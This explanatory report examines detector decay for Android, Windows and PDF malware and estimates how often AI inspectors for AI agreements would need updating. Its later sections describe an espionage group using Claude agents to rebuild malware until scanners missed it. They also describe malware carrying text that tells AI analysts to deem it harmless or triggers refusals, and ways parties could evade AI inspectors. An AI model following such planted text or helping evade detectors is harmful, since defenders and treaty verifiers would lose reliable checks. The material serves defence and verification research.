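In *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the same study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues trained Drebin and DeepDrebin on apps from 2014 and tested them, without retraining, on apps from 2015 to 2018. The dataset contained 259,230 apps. With random splits, Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. The table shows the AUT of the F1 score for each quarter of the test without retraining, with Drebin first and DeepDrebin second.

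| Test year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.67 |
| 2016 | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.41 |
| 2017 | 0.31 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.44 / 0.44 |
| 2018 | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.14 / 0.13 |

Drebin's score hardly changed for nine months and then fell by about a third in the next six. It partly recovered in 2017 and 2018, although nobody had updated the classifier, and then collapsed in the last quarter. The recovery may have occurred because the malware of mid-2018 resembled that of 2014 more than the malware of early 2017 did. The figure for late 2016 is less certain than the others because AndroZoo collected fewer apps in those months.

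A steady rate of decay, such as a half-life, would describe these scores poorly. From the second quarter of 2016 on, the scores of Drebin, which adds up weights, and DeepDrebin, a neural network, moved almost together. This suggests that changes in the apps mattered more than the type of model, at least for models that use the same features. DeepDrebin did better than Drebin in the second year but worse in the third, so the earlier finding that it ages more slowly did not hold over the longer period.

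Drebin's false alarms eventually increased, from 596 harmless apps wrongly flagged in the first two years to 2,605 in the next two. The later years contained nearly twice as many apps, but that explains only part of the increase.

### How much retraining restores, and how many labels it needs

Kan and colleagues then updated the classifiers with the test apps at the end of each month. In one version, they added every app with its correct label. In the others, they labelled only the apps with the least certain predictions, a method called uncertainty sampling. An app given a 52% chance of being malware is labelled before one given a 97% chance, because its label is more useful for setting the boundary between malware and harmless apps.

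| Apps labelled each month | Labels over four years | Drebin, AUT | DeepDrebin, AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Least certain 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Least certain 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Least certain 10% | 20,127 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Least certain 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps brought almost half the benefit of labelling all of them. An average company can review 80 apps a day by hand, so labelling 1% would take about half a day's work each month. Labelling every app in the four-year test would take about 2,500 working days, or roughly ten years. For a whole app store with 10,000 new apps a day, 1% is 100 apps a day, which is more than an average company can review.

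Uncertainty sampling never picks malware that the classifier confidently classifies as harmless. This weakness matters more against deliberate evasion, because a successful evader's malware is likely to be classified that way. An operator could guard against this by also labelling a few apps at random.

Even with full monthly retraining, both classifiers scored slightly lower than they did with random splits. New malware can appear at any time during a month, but the classifier is not trained on it until the month ends.

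A classifier can also leave low-confidence cases for a person to examine. Over the four years, Drebin set aside 29,391 apps and DeepDrebin 35,127. Their AUTs on the remaining apps were 0.54 and 0.61, so this helped less than labelling 1% of the apps for retraining, and it left far more apps to examine. In the two-year study, MaMaDroid's AUT fell from 0.32 to 0.28 after it set aside 3,595 apps, presumably because it misclassified much of the new malware with high confidence.

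Pendlebury and colleagues raised MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.53 without any new labels. They discarded harmless apps from its training data until the share of malware rose from 10% to 50%. The number of malicious apps it missed fell by more than half, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160. A detector can therefore seem to age more slowly just because it flags more apps, both malicious and harmless.

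### Waiting for the right labels

All these retraining experiments assumed that the correct labels were available at the end of each month. But the labels came from antivirus products, through the scanning service VirusTotal, and these products sometimes change their verdicts. An app that looked harmless at first may later turn out to be malware. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did. Miller and colleagues found that the verdicts settle after about a year, which is partly why Pendlebury and colleagues used no apps from after 2016.

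An operator who wants settled labels would therefore have to train on apps that are at least a year old. Even with monthly retraining, the classifier would always be about as out of date as Drebin was at the start of 2016, when Drebin scored 0.50. This comparison is rough because it relies on a single training year.

The alternative is to use the early verdicts. Many of them will be right, since McAfee's median delay in Oberheide and colleagues' test was 40 days, far less than a year. But new malware that no product has detected yet will be labelled "harmless", and retraining will teach the classifier to allow it. Selective labelling helps because it leaves few enough apps for people to check by hand. User reports, which give Gmail its labels, help little with malware that stays hidden.

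Pendlebury and colleagues left out the 13% or so of AndroZoo apps that only one, two or three antivirus products flagged. These are probably among the hardest to judge, so the classifiers might have done worse on a complete sample. Malware that every product missed would have counted as harmless, so a classifier that correctly flagged it would have been charged with a false positive.

### Retraining only when the data change

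Operators can save labels and computing power by retraining only when the data has changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* compares three schedules: never retraining, retraining on every batch of 50 samples, and retraining only when a drift detector raises an alarm.

The best of the three drift detectors learns what a typical sample in one batch looks like, then counts the outliers in the next. For example, if the threshold for a change is 0.20, the detector raises an alarm when the ratio of outliers to typical samples rises from 0.10 in the old batch to 0.35 in the new one. Detection requires no labels, but the retraining that follows does.

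A small neural network was right 82.5% of the time when it was never retrained and 96.7% of the time when it was retrained on every batch. With the drift detector, it was right 94.9% of the time and needed about 65% fewer rounds of retraining. With the other two detectors, accuracy was slightly lower, and the number of retraining rounds fell by 58% and 69%.

These figures are little evidence of how well classifiers detect malware, because the task was to tell two families of Android malware apart, with no harmless apps involved. The researchers also tuned each model on its own test samples, and they describe the results as an upper bound. They did not try a fixed schedule that retrains on every third batch, which would save about as much work, so it isn't clear how much the drift detector's timing helped.

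Researchers have also tried to make each new label more useful. In a 2023 paper on continuous learning, Chen, Ding and Wagner introduced HCC, a neural network that uses the names of malware families as well as the labels "malware" and "harmless". This helps it separate the classes more clearly.

### The same years, two different answers

In 2025, Chow and colleagues tested five classifiers, including Drebin, DeepDrebin and HCC, on two well-known collections of Android apps, APIGraph and Transcendent. Both collections covered 2014 to 2018 and followed the rules that Pendlebury and colleagues proposed. Transcendent has the same 259,230 apps and dates as Kan and colleagues' data. The researchers trained each classifier on one year's apps and tested it on the next year's, for four pairs of years.

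| Classifier | APIGraph, mean AUT | APIGraph, range | Transcendent, mean AUT | Transcendent, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.86 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64–0.79 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.89 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.68 | 0.52–0.82 |
| HCC | 0.90 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.71 | 0.62–0.82 |

When the researchers trained Drebin on data from 2014 and tested it on data from 2015, it scored 0.90 on one collection and 0.69 on the other. That gap of 0.21 is as large as the drop Kan and colleagues found after an extra year without updates, when Drebin's AUT fell from 0.72 in the first year to 0.51 in the second. On Transcendent, HCC was barely better than Drebin, which is nine years older, though HCC's designers meant it to be retrained more often.

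Much of the gap is probably due to where the apps came from. Nearly all of APIGraph's harmless apps were available on Google Play, while 82% of its malware came from VirusShare, an archive of malware samples. A classifier can score well on such data by learning to recognise the source. Chow and colleagues showed this with new samples from AndroZoo, in which 10% of the test apps were malware.

| Training apps | Test apps | Drebin, F1 | HCC, F1 |
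|---|---|---|---|
| All from Google Play | All from Google Play | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| All from Google Play | All from other markets | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Harmless from Google Play, malware from elsewhere | Same sources | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Harmless from Google Play, malware from elsewhere | Sources swapped | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The classifiers with the best scores had mainly learned which market an app came from. When the researchers swapped the sources, these classifiers did worse than a program that flags everything. Developers of an AI inspector could easily make the same mistake. Real breaches would be rare, so they might train it on invented breaches and real records of compliance, and it could then learn to recognise invented text rather than breaches.

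Measured decay also depends on how apps are dated. Both collections used the date when someone built each app or first sent it to VirusTotal, which are usually about the same time. Chow and colleagues instead used the date on which AndroZoo found each app, a better guide to when people could download it. Classifiers trained on Transcendent's apps from 2016 had seemed stable through 2017 and the first half of 2018, but with the new dates, the performance of all five declined. Pendlebury and colleagues had also used build dates, so their results may understate the real decay.

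AndroZoo also keeps adding apps with old build dates, so a researcher who follows the same sampling rules today will get a different mix of malware families for 2014 to 2018 than one who followed them in 2018.

A decay figure therefore depends on the collection of apps, the dates and the training year, so a figure from a single test is weak evidence. Chow and colleagues recommend averaging the AUT over several training years and reporting how much it varies. Averaging reduces the effect of an unusually favorable training year, but it can't correct a collection whose malware and harmless apps come from different places.

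### Windows programs and PDF files

Kan and colleagues expected slower decay outside Android, because Windows and the PDF format change less often. For Windows they used EMBER, a collection of about 400,000 programs from 2017 and 2018. A classifier trained on the first three months had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21, well above Drebin's 0.61 over its first two years. Its F1 score dropped in January 2018 and then levelled off. But EMBER's creators had deliberately included harder malware in the 2018 data, so this drop doesn't show how fast Windows malware changed.

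For PDF files, a classifier trained on four weeks of data from 2012 had an AUT of 0.97 over the following ten weeks, with no lasting decline. Drebin also held steady for its first nine months, so ten weeks is probably too short to show how fast the PDF classifier ages. The Windows comparison is also flawed because EMBER counted a program as malware only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it, compared with four for the Android apps. Malware that 40 products recognise is probably easier to detect.

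Newer work tries to show what has changed as well as how much. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes an experiment by Kalný and colleagues on EMBER2024, a more recent collection. They trained decision trees, which classify a file through a series of yes-or-no questions, on successive periods for six malware families and compared the results to measure drift. Jurečková and Jureček compared rules learned from original malware with rules learned from artificially evolved versions to find which features' values had changed. Readable rules would suit an AI inspector, since the parties have to approve each new version and would want to know why it is needed.

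*Trident* uses language models with features that describe what a program does when it runs. Moser and colleagues had recommended this kind of evidence because it is harder to disguise than code, so these features may also stay useful for longer.

### Ageing and deliberate evasion

Drebin and MaMaDroid were research classifiers, so malware makers had little reason to evade them. The decay in these tests came from new families, new versions and attempts to evade other detectors. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as a worst case of concept drift, and their curves don't include it.

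*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied ageing and deliberate evasion separately, and examines them together on more than a decade of Android apps. Retraining probably helps less against deliberate evasion than against ordinary ageing, because a detector retrained on last month's malware learns what malware makers have already done, and an evader who can test against the new version can do something else. Drebin's nine good months are therefore a poor guide to how long a detector would last against someone trying to evade it.

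## Malware rebuilt by AI agents when it is detected

An evader who can see each detection can respond to it immediately. Customers of Scan4You and AVCheck did much of this work by hand. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of spies that gave the job to AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The group used Claude models, which Anthropic makes.

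### GTG-20006 and its loop

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for a Russian espionage group, which public reporting links to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. Its tools included two families of Windows malware, a password stealer and a kit for attacking phones.

In the past, such a group would use a set of tools until antivirus companies had signatures for them, and then had to pay for new ones. GTG-20006 automated the replacement:

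1. AI agents monitored whether known security products detected the group's tools.
2. When a product flagged a tool, the agents modified and rebuilt it.
3. They repeated this until the tool went undetected.
4. The group put the new version on disposable servers, ready for use against victims.

People stepped in mainly to refine the written instructions that guided the agents. The group also used Claude to replace malware that security products had flagged inside victims' networks.

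Citadel's users could already test files automatically. Repacking was also common, but it leaves the original program unchanged. An agent with the source code can change the program itself, which used to take a skilled programmer.

Using Claude carried the risk that Anthropic would intervene, a risk Scan4You's customers did not face. Anthropic discovered the activity, disrupted it, and shared what it had learned with authorities and other companies. A group that ran an open model on its own computers would avoid that risk.

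Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable and new, so this one says little about what most attackers do.

### Stopping the victim's updates

Some of the group's Windows malware was designed to freeze security updates on the victim's computer. If this worked, an antivirus signature for the malware would not reach the infected computer, even if the antivirus company released it within hours. Anthropic doesn't say how many computers this worked on.

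Malware can't block updates in this way if the scanners run on a central service, as in CloudAV. A company can also investigate any computer that stops fetching updates, although many will have stopped only because they are switched off.

Attackers often ask AI for help with weakening security software. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 55% had used Claude to work on impairing defences, 65% to work on disguising files or information, and 69% to work on developing tools such as malware. The sample included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and the figures don't measure how often the results worked.

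If both parties to an agreement must sign each new version of an AI inspector, a party that has learned to evade the current version might be able to block the next one by refusing to sign it. The agreement could prevent this by giving every version an expiry date.

### Whether attackers can outpace defenders

Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, and that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past traditional detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them. This prediction is based on the loop's design. In the case study, Anthropic doesn't report how long a rebuild took, how many attempts a tool needed, which products the agents checked, or how often the rebuilt tools got past a victim's defences.

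A simple model shows how much faster rebuilding could help. Suppose defenders take a time D to respond to each new build, and the attacker then takes a time A to replace it. The attacker has an undetected tool for this share of the time:

D / (D + A).

The times in the table are invented.

| Defenders respond in | Attacker rebuilds in | Share of time with an undetected tool | Builds in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
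| 5 days | 10 days | 33% | 2 |
| 5 days | 1 hour | 99% | 6 |
| 1 hour | 10 days | 0.4% | 3 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 360 |

An attacker with a very fast loop needs only six builds a month to stay undetected almost all the time against slow defenders. The number of builds is therefore a poor measure of how fast the attacker can work. In the model, every new build is assumed to evade the defenders' last response. That holds for a blocklist of hashes, but a rule based on the program's behaviour may catch the next build too.

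ReversingLabs, which sells malware detection, published its own findings about the group's malware in October 2026. In 25 days it received five builds of a stager, a small program that fetches further malware. All five had different hashes. The company compared them with fuzzy hashing, which gives similar files similar hashes, and found only two variants of the code. Two well-chosen rules might therefore have detected all five builds without a separate hash for each.

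ReversingLabs acknowledges that it can't tell from its data whether AI made the builds. The pace doesn't suggest AI either, because five builds in 25 days is about one every six days, and the malware families that Caballero and colleagues downloaded most often in 2010 changed their files about as often. The company may not have received every build, though.

The company says it identified the malware weeks before Anthropic published its report. But the report covers activity up to August 2026, so the malware could have been in use for some time before anyone identified it.

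The malware in another set of attacks from 2026 changed even less between builds. Rogue Authority's *One VHDX kit, five lures* (2026) compares five builds of a phishing kit used from September to November. All five contained the same programs, with different names, keys and servers. The bait documents varied much more, and ChatGPT wrote two of them. The attackers apparently used AI to deceive the recipients and saw no need to rewrite the malware.

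### How much AI-linked malware reaches victims

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) describes a search for 405 AI-linked samples in the records of its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and the company's products raised an alert for each. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how malware is written but not how it runs, so existing methods still catch it.

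The 405 samples came from the company's own analysis system, from VirusTotal and from published research. Unit 42 included any sample that used AI to function, was delivered with AI-themed bait or had AI in its branding, including a cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its filename. Most of the samples that never reached customers were demonstrations, files that security teams had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI-related name. Some of the 12 were also only loosely connected to AI, including one that was counted because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-themed bait.

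The study is weak evidence about loops like GTG-20006's, for several reasons:

- **Dates.** The records from customers' computers end in June 2025, about six months before the period that Anthropic's report covers.
- **Exact matches.** Unit 42 searched for the hashes of the 405 files, so a rebuilt copy of the same malware would not have counted.
- **No comparison.** Unit 42 did not run the same search for ordinary malware. Verizon had found only 0.5% of malware hashes at more than one organisation, so 3% may not be unusually low.
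- **Known samples.** Somebody had to recognise a file as malware linked to AI before it could enter the collection. A tool that agents have rebuilt until nothing flags it is less likely to be there.

Most of the 12 samples were builds of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several researchers believe was partly written with AI. Unit 42 counts seven builds in six days (its list of hashes contains eight) and takes this pace as a sign of AI assistance. But Securitysuite's files changed even faster in 2010, though perhaps only through repacking, so a fast pace alone doesn't show that AI was involved.

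Arctic Wolf, another security company, reports that 39% of the AI-assisted samples it analysed had no detections from signature-based antivirus products when it collected them. In a 2007 test by Oberheide and colleagues, ten scanners together missed only 12% of day-old malware. But the two collections may be very different, and some of Arctic Wolf's samples may have been experiments that nobody used. Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of its samples to known attacks or attackers.

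The two companies' results are compatible, because malware that antivirus software has no signature for can still be detected when it runs. For example, the sample that reached the most organisations in Unit 42's study was a fake recipe app with a valid code signature, which made it look legitimate at first. Palo Alto's products blocked it because its signer was unusual and it appeared to be packed or encrypted, and a test run in the company's cloud confirmed that it was malicious.

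Some malware contacts a language model while running. SiliconANGLE (2025) summarises a Google report from November 2025 on several such programs. One, PROMPTFLUX, prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code every hour so that antivirus products won't recognise it. This resembles a metamorphic virus, except that the rewriting happens on Google's servers. Google can therefore cut off access, and a monitor on the victim's network may detect the requests. GTG-20006's agents rebuilt tools before sending them to victims, so the finished malware didn't need to contact a model.

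Early programs of this kind seem to have been poor. Creative Collaboration's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) reports that they were ineffective and easily detected. That may be too dismissive, since SiliconANGLE reports that APT28, a group linked to Russia, used one of them, PROMPTSTEAL. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises Unit 42's study of two more samples. In one, the connection to a language model did not work. The other asked a model whether a computer was safe to infect before installing the rest of the malware.

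On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The AI tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier. These findings concern agents that break into networks, so they apply only indirectly to rebuilt malware.

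A week later, the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The November findings describe attacks that organisations had reported by then, so they may already understate what attackers could do with the newest models.

### Text addressed to the AI analyst

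Security analysts increasingly extract the readable text from a suspicious file and ask a language model what the file does. Because the model receives the question and the text together, it may follow a sentence in the file that looks like an instruction, which older scanners could not do. A malware author can therefore try to influence the verdict by putting instructions for the model in the file.

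Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes what appeared to be the first documented malware to include instructions for an AI system to classify it as harmless. TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way to tell AI-based detection* reports that the attempt failed.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a Cisco Talos post, traces the practice through 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026. Cisco Talos is a security research group that tracks malware with AI features. The samples belong to four families. The first was a short script with a comment telling AI systems that they did not need to analyse it because it only generated prime numbers, though it contained no code for doing so. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts by at least four actors.

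Other malware authors try to stop the analysis before it reaches the malicious code. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script from a Russia-aligned group that included a request of the kind language models are trained to refuse. The group apparently hoped the model would then refuse to read further. In another case, a file repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to use up the amount of text a model can handle at once. A scanner should therefore never pass a file because its model refused to answer or reached this limit.

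In Cisco Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. If a scanner ran three independent checks and any one of them could raise an alarm, all three would fail about 4% of the time (0.35³ ≈ 0.04). Real checks would not be independent, because text that misleads one model will often mislead a similar one, so the combined failure rate would probably be between 4% and 35%.

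A party with its own copy of an AI inspector might do much better than 35%, because it could have an agent write thousands of versions of such text, test them all, and use only the most reliable one. Malware authors often don't know which model will read their file or what question the analyst will ask.

Fetterman argues that text written to influence an AI scanner is always detectable, because the model has to be able to read it. He recommends building scanners that treat any text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction. A scanner could count an attempt to address it as a sign that the file is malicious. But some harmless files contain similar text, just as Christodorescu and Jha's paper contained virus signatures and set off an antivirus program. An AI company's records would be full of instructions written for its own models, so an AI inspector would need to tell those apart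 from text meant for the inspector.

### Defenders' use of AI

AI can also help defenders write detections faster. *Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) describes a Check Point researcher's use of generative AI to analyze XLoader, a heavily encrypted malware family whose makers released new versions faster than researchers could study them. The AI replaced days of manual analysis.

An AI agent also compared the phishing kit's five builds. According to Rogue Authority, Claude ran the analysis tools and wrote the article. It identified which parts of the kit had stayed the same, which someone must know to write a signature that will still work after the next rebuild.

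Faster analysis shortens only part of the response time. Suppose defenders take two days to notice a new build, two days to analyse it, and one day to test and release a detection. If AI reduces the analysis to an hour, the total falls from five days to about three. AI could also shorten the wait before analysis by sorting incoming samples, much as Google's language model reviews the spam that Gmail users report.

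Published figures on how well AI-written detections work are hard to find. Without knowing how many later builds these detections catch and how many harmless files they flag, it is impossible to say whether defenders have gained as much from AI as attackers have.

The NCSC's plans for defence include "red" AI agents that would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that would spot and contain attacks as they happen, according to Futurescot. But David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough, Martin reports.

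Defenders also have more to lose from a mistake. If GTG-20006's agents produced a build that didn't work, the group could discard it and have the agents try again. A faulty detection could disable customers' computers, as one from McAfee did in 2010. It is therefore safer for defenders to automate writing detections than releasing them.

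## Estimating how often an AI inspector would need updating

An estimate of how often an AI inspector would need updating has to start from the measurements for spam filters and antivirus products. Their time scales run from hours to years, and much of that range arises because researchers measured different things and only some of the detectors faced people trying to evade them.

### Decay times from the cases

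| Detector | What was measured | Time scale | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin rules posted on a mailing list, Wilton | Loss of about 80% of a rule's effectiveness | 16 hours | An impression, without data |
| Malware hashes, Caballero and colleagues | Time for an average family to get a new file | 11 days; under half a day for Securitysuite | Other signatures may still match the new file |
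| McAfee's scanner, Oberheide and colleagues | Average delay before an update caught a sample | 48 days | Leaves out samples that no update caught |
| Network signatures, Caballero and colleagues | Fall from 92% to 77% of downloads matched | 2 months | Malware makers did not know about the signatures |
| One SpamAssassin rule, Mason | Rule still matched a good portion of spam | 8 months after release | Mason picked a rule that had lasted |
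| Experimental spam filter, Martins da Cruz and Cormack | Rise in error from about 0.015% to 0.025% | 10 months | Spammers had never faced the filter |
| Drebin on Android apps, Kan and colleagues | F1 score steady near 0.74 for nine months, then down to 0.50 | 15 months | Results differ greatly between collections of apps |
| SpamAssassin releases, Guerra and colleagues | Share of 2010 spam caught: at least 70% by a three-year-old release, under 30% by a five-year-old one | 3 to 5 years | Estimated from catch rates for the whole archive |

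Gmail and GTG-20006 are missing from the table because neither Google nor Anthropic has published a comparable figure.

The longer times are poor evidence that a detector can withstand a determined evader. In most of those rows, evaders did not know about the detector or had easier targets. The shortest times come from features that are easy to change, such as the bytes of a file. Unless an AI inspector relies on evidence that is hard to change, the shortest times are probably the better guide, because the parties would know the inspector well.

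The figures also measure different things. The results for Drebin and the network signatures show how a detector ages without updates. The hash figure shows how fast evaders rebuild, and the McAfee figure shows how fast a company responds. Ageing and the race between evaders and defenders therefore need separate models. The two models below are illustrations with invented numbers.

### A model of gradual decay

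Suppose a new version of an inspector detects a share d₀ of breaches on the day of its release. Detection then falls towards a floor, f, which is the share it would still catch if nobody ever updated it. After t days, detection is

f + (d₀ − f)e^(−t/τ).

The time constant, τ, sets the speed. After τ days, detection has lost 63% of the distance between its starting point and the floor. If developers release a new version every T days and each one restores detection to d₀, average detection is

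f + (d₀ − f)(τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ)).

The table uses d₀ = 0.95 and f = 0.50.

| Update interval | τ = 180 days | τ = 30 days | τ = 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 1 week | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 30 days | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| 90 days | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

If an AI inspector's performance decays slowly, it loses little between monthly updates but a lot between yearly ones. If the decay has a time constant of one day, an inspector updated monthly performs near its lowest level almost all the time.

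We can't tell from these cases which column is right. The decline in Caballero and colleagues' network signatures fits a τ of about four and a half months if the floor is 50%, or about eleven months if the floor is zero. Two measurements aren't enough to determine both τ and the floor. Drebin's uneven decline doesn't fit the curve at all.

The delay before installing an update matters as much as the interval between updates. If the parties take 30 days to test and sign each version, it is a month out of date when they install it. With a τ of 180 days, this delay lowers average detection under monthly updates from 0.91 to 0.85, the same as for updates every three months with no delay. Even with daily updates, the average could not rise above 0.88.

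The average also assumes that breaches are spread evenly over time. A party that can choose when to commit a breach would wait until just before an update. With yearly updates and a τ of 180 days, detection on the last day of the cycle is only 0.56.

### A model of a race

The formula used earlier for rebuilt malware also applies here. If the parties take time W to respond to an evasion and the evader then takes time E to find another, the evader has a working evasion for W / (W + E) of the time.

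With a response time of two days, an evader who needs a week goes undetected 22% of the time, and one who needs an hour goes undetected 98% of the time. Combining McAfee's average delay of 48 days with the average malware family's 11 days would give 81%, but this is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different years and samples.

An evasion that gets past the inspector's main method may still leave other evidence, so detection may not fall to zero. If detection drops to a floor f while an evasion works and returns to d₀ after each fix, average detection is d₀ − (d₀ − f) × W/(W + E). The table again uses d₀ = 0.95.

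| Response time | Evader's time | Evasion works | Average detection, f = 0.50 | Average detection, f = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 7 days | 22% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 30 days | 1 hour | 99.9% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 days | 1 hour | 98% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 96% | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Against a fast evader, effort does more good raising the floor than shortening the update interval. If the evader needs only an hour to evade a new version, cutting the response time from 30 days to one day raises average detection by about two percentage points, while raising the floor from 0.50 to 0.80 adds about 30 points. To keep such an evader undetected for no more than 10% of the time, the parties would have to respond within seven minutes, which is hardly possible if both have to sign each new version.

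### What sets the floor

The floor depends on evidence that an evader can't easily change or hide. For example, according to *If you can't trust then verify*, American nuclear inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile. Knowing exactly how the inspections worked would not have helped the Russians fit a missile into a smaller container.

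Software has few constraints that firm, but independent methods can support each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks on large-scale AI development. One uses security features in AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If an inspector at its floor catches half of all breaches and whistleblowers independently reveal 40%, together they catch 70%.

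Some breaches may leave nothing for the inspector to examine. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers secret data centres the hardest problem for an agreement that restricts AI research. Scher cites a study that found about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading AI models took less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. No one has a reliable way to find every cluster that small. Updating an inspector that reads declared data centres' records would not help find them.

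Incomplete records cause the same problem on a smaller scale. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) proposes an automated "Inspector" that judges whether an AI system complies with the law, and warns that the Inspector may wrongly pass a system if the input it receives omits relevant information. A newer model would make the same mistake given the same input.

### What the proposals say about updates

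In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system could help the convention's members collect, compare and interpret information, but can't create a verification regime they haven't agreed to.

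Proposals for verifying agreements about AI itself are more detailed. Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research. In one, an AI system reads all the code at high-risk organisations and outputs only findings about compliance, for example that a program contains a new training method. Outsiders would need proof that the review ran every time it should, and confidence that nobody could trick the AI. Scher gives no schedule for updating the AI.

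*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that all sides have verified, where they could run checks without exposing private data. It estimates that, with a serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years.

Baker and colleagues compare AI auditors with human auditors and with software that runs a fixed list of tests. An AI auditor can design new tests in response to what it finds, so it may cope better than fixed software with a trick its makers did not foresee. Its memory can be wiped afterwards, unlike a human's. Shumailov and colleagues also want the model to keep nothing between uses. Erasing the memory protects the parties' secrets, but the inspector then learns nothing from one inspection to the next, and its developers may get no new examples for retraining.

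*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deals with updates most directly. Its design separates the devices that record evidence from the software that examines it. The recording devices are simple and nobody can reprogram them. The examining software, which may include AI inspectors, can change as rules change, without new hardware. The draft doesn't specify how often the parties should update the software or how they would approve a new version.

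### Parties that fear being caught

A company or state that breaks an agreement risks more than a spammer, who loses almost nothing when a filter blocks a message. It may lose the agreement itself, and Scher suggests that individual researchers could face prison. The people involved are also easier to identify. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI development, although this will matter less as AI systems do more of the research.

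Cankaya uses a model by Aumann and Lindell in which a party cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. To deter cheating, the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught has to exceed the gain. If a party that was caught would lose ten times what it could gain, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it. An inspector whose detection rate had fallen to 50% could then still deter cheating, whereas a spam filter that missed half of all spam would be close to useless.

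Repeated breaches also add to the risk. If a share p of a party's records contain breaches and an inspector checks n records at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When 1% of records contain breaches, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya's formula assumes that the inspector recognises every breach it examines. If it recognises only half, the chance falls to 78%, and it takes about 600 checks to get back to 95%. More checks don't help if the inspected party has found an evasion that works every time.

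A party that fears detection needs an evasion that almost always works. If it must hide 20 records and each has a 90% chance of passing, all 20 will pass only about 12% of the time, assuming the results are independent. A careful party would therefore take longer to find an evasion it dared to use, which increases E in the race model.

It might also be much better than most spammers at finding one. Cankaya assumes that the parties could be states with the world's most advanced hacking abilities. He also assumes that they could test attacks in secret on replicas of the system and use only those that proved reliable. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details of the checks confidential while outsiders examine the rest, so that a party can't test its attacks against all of them. As with secret signatures, this would make appeals harder.

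### Rare breaches and false alarms

An update helps only if the developers have learned something since the last one. Gmail's developers get new examples from users' reports, and the Android researchers had thousands of new apps to label. An AI inspector's developers might see only one confirmed breach in several years if the parties mostly keep the agreement. They would have to rely on invented breaches and on testers paid to look for evasions, so a monthly release might contain little new.

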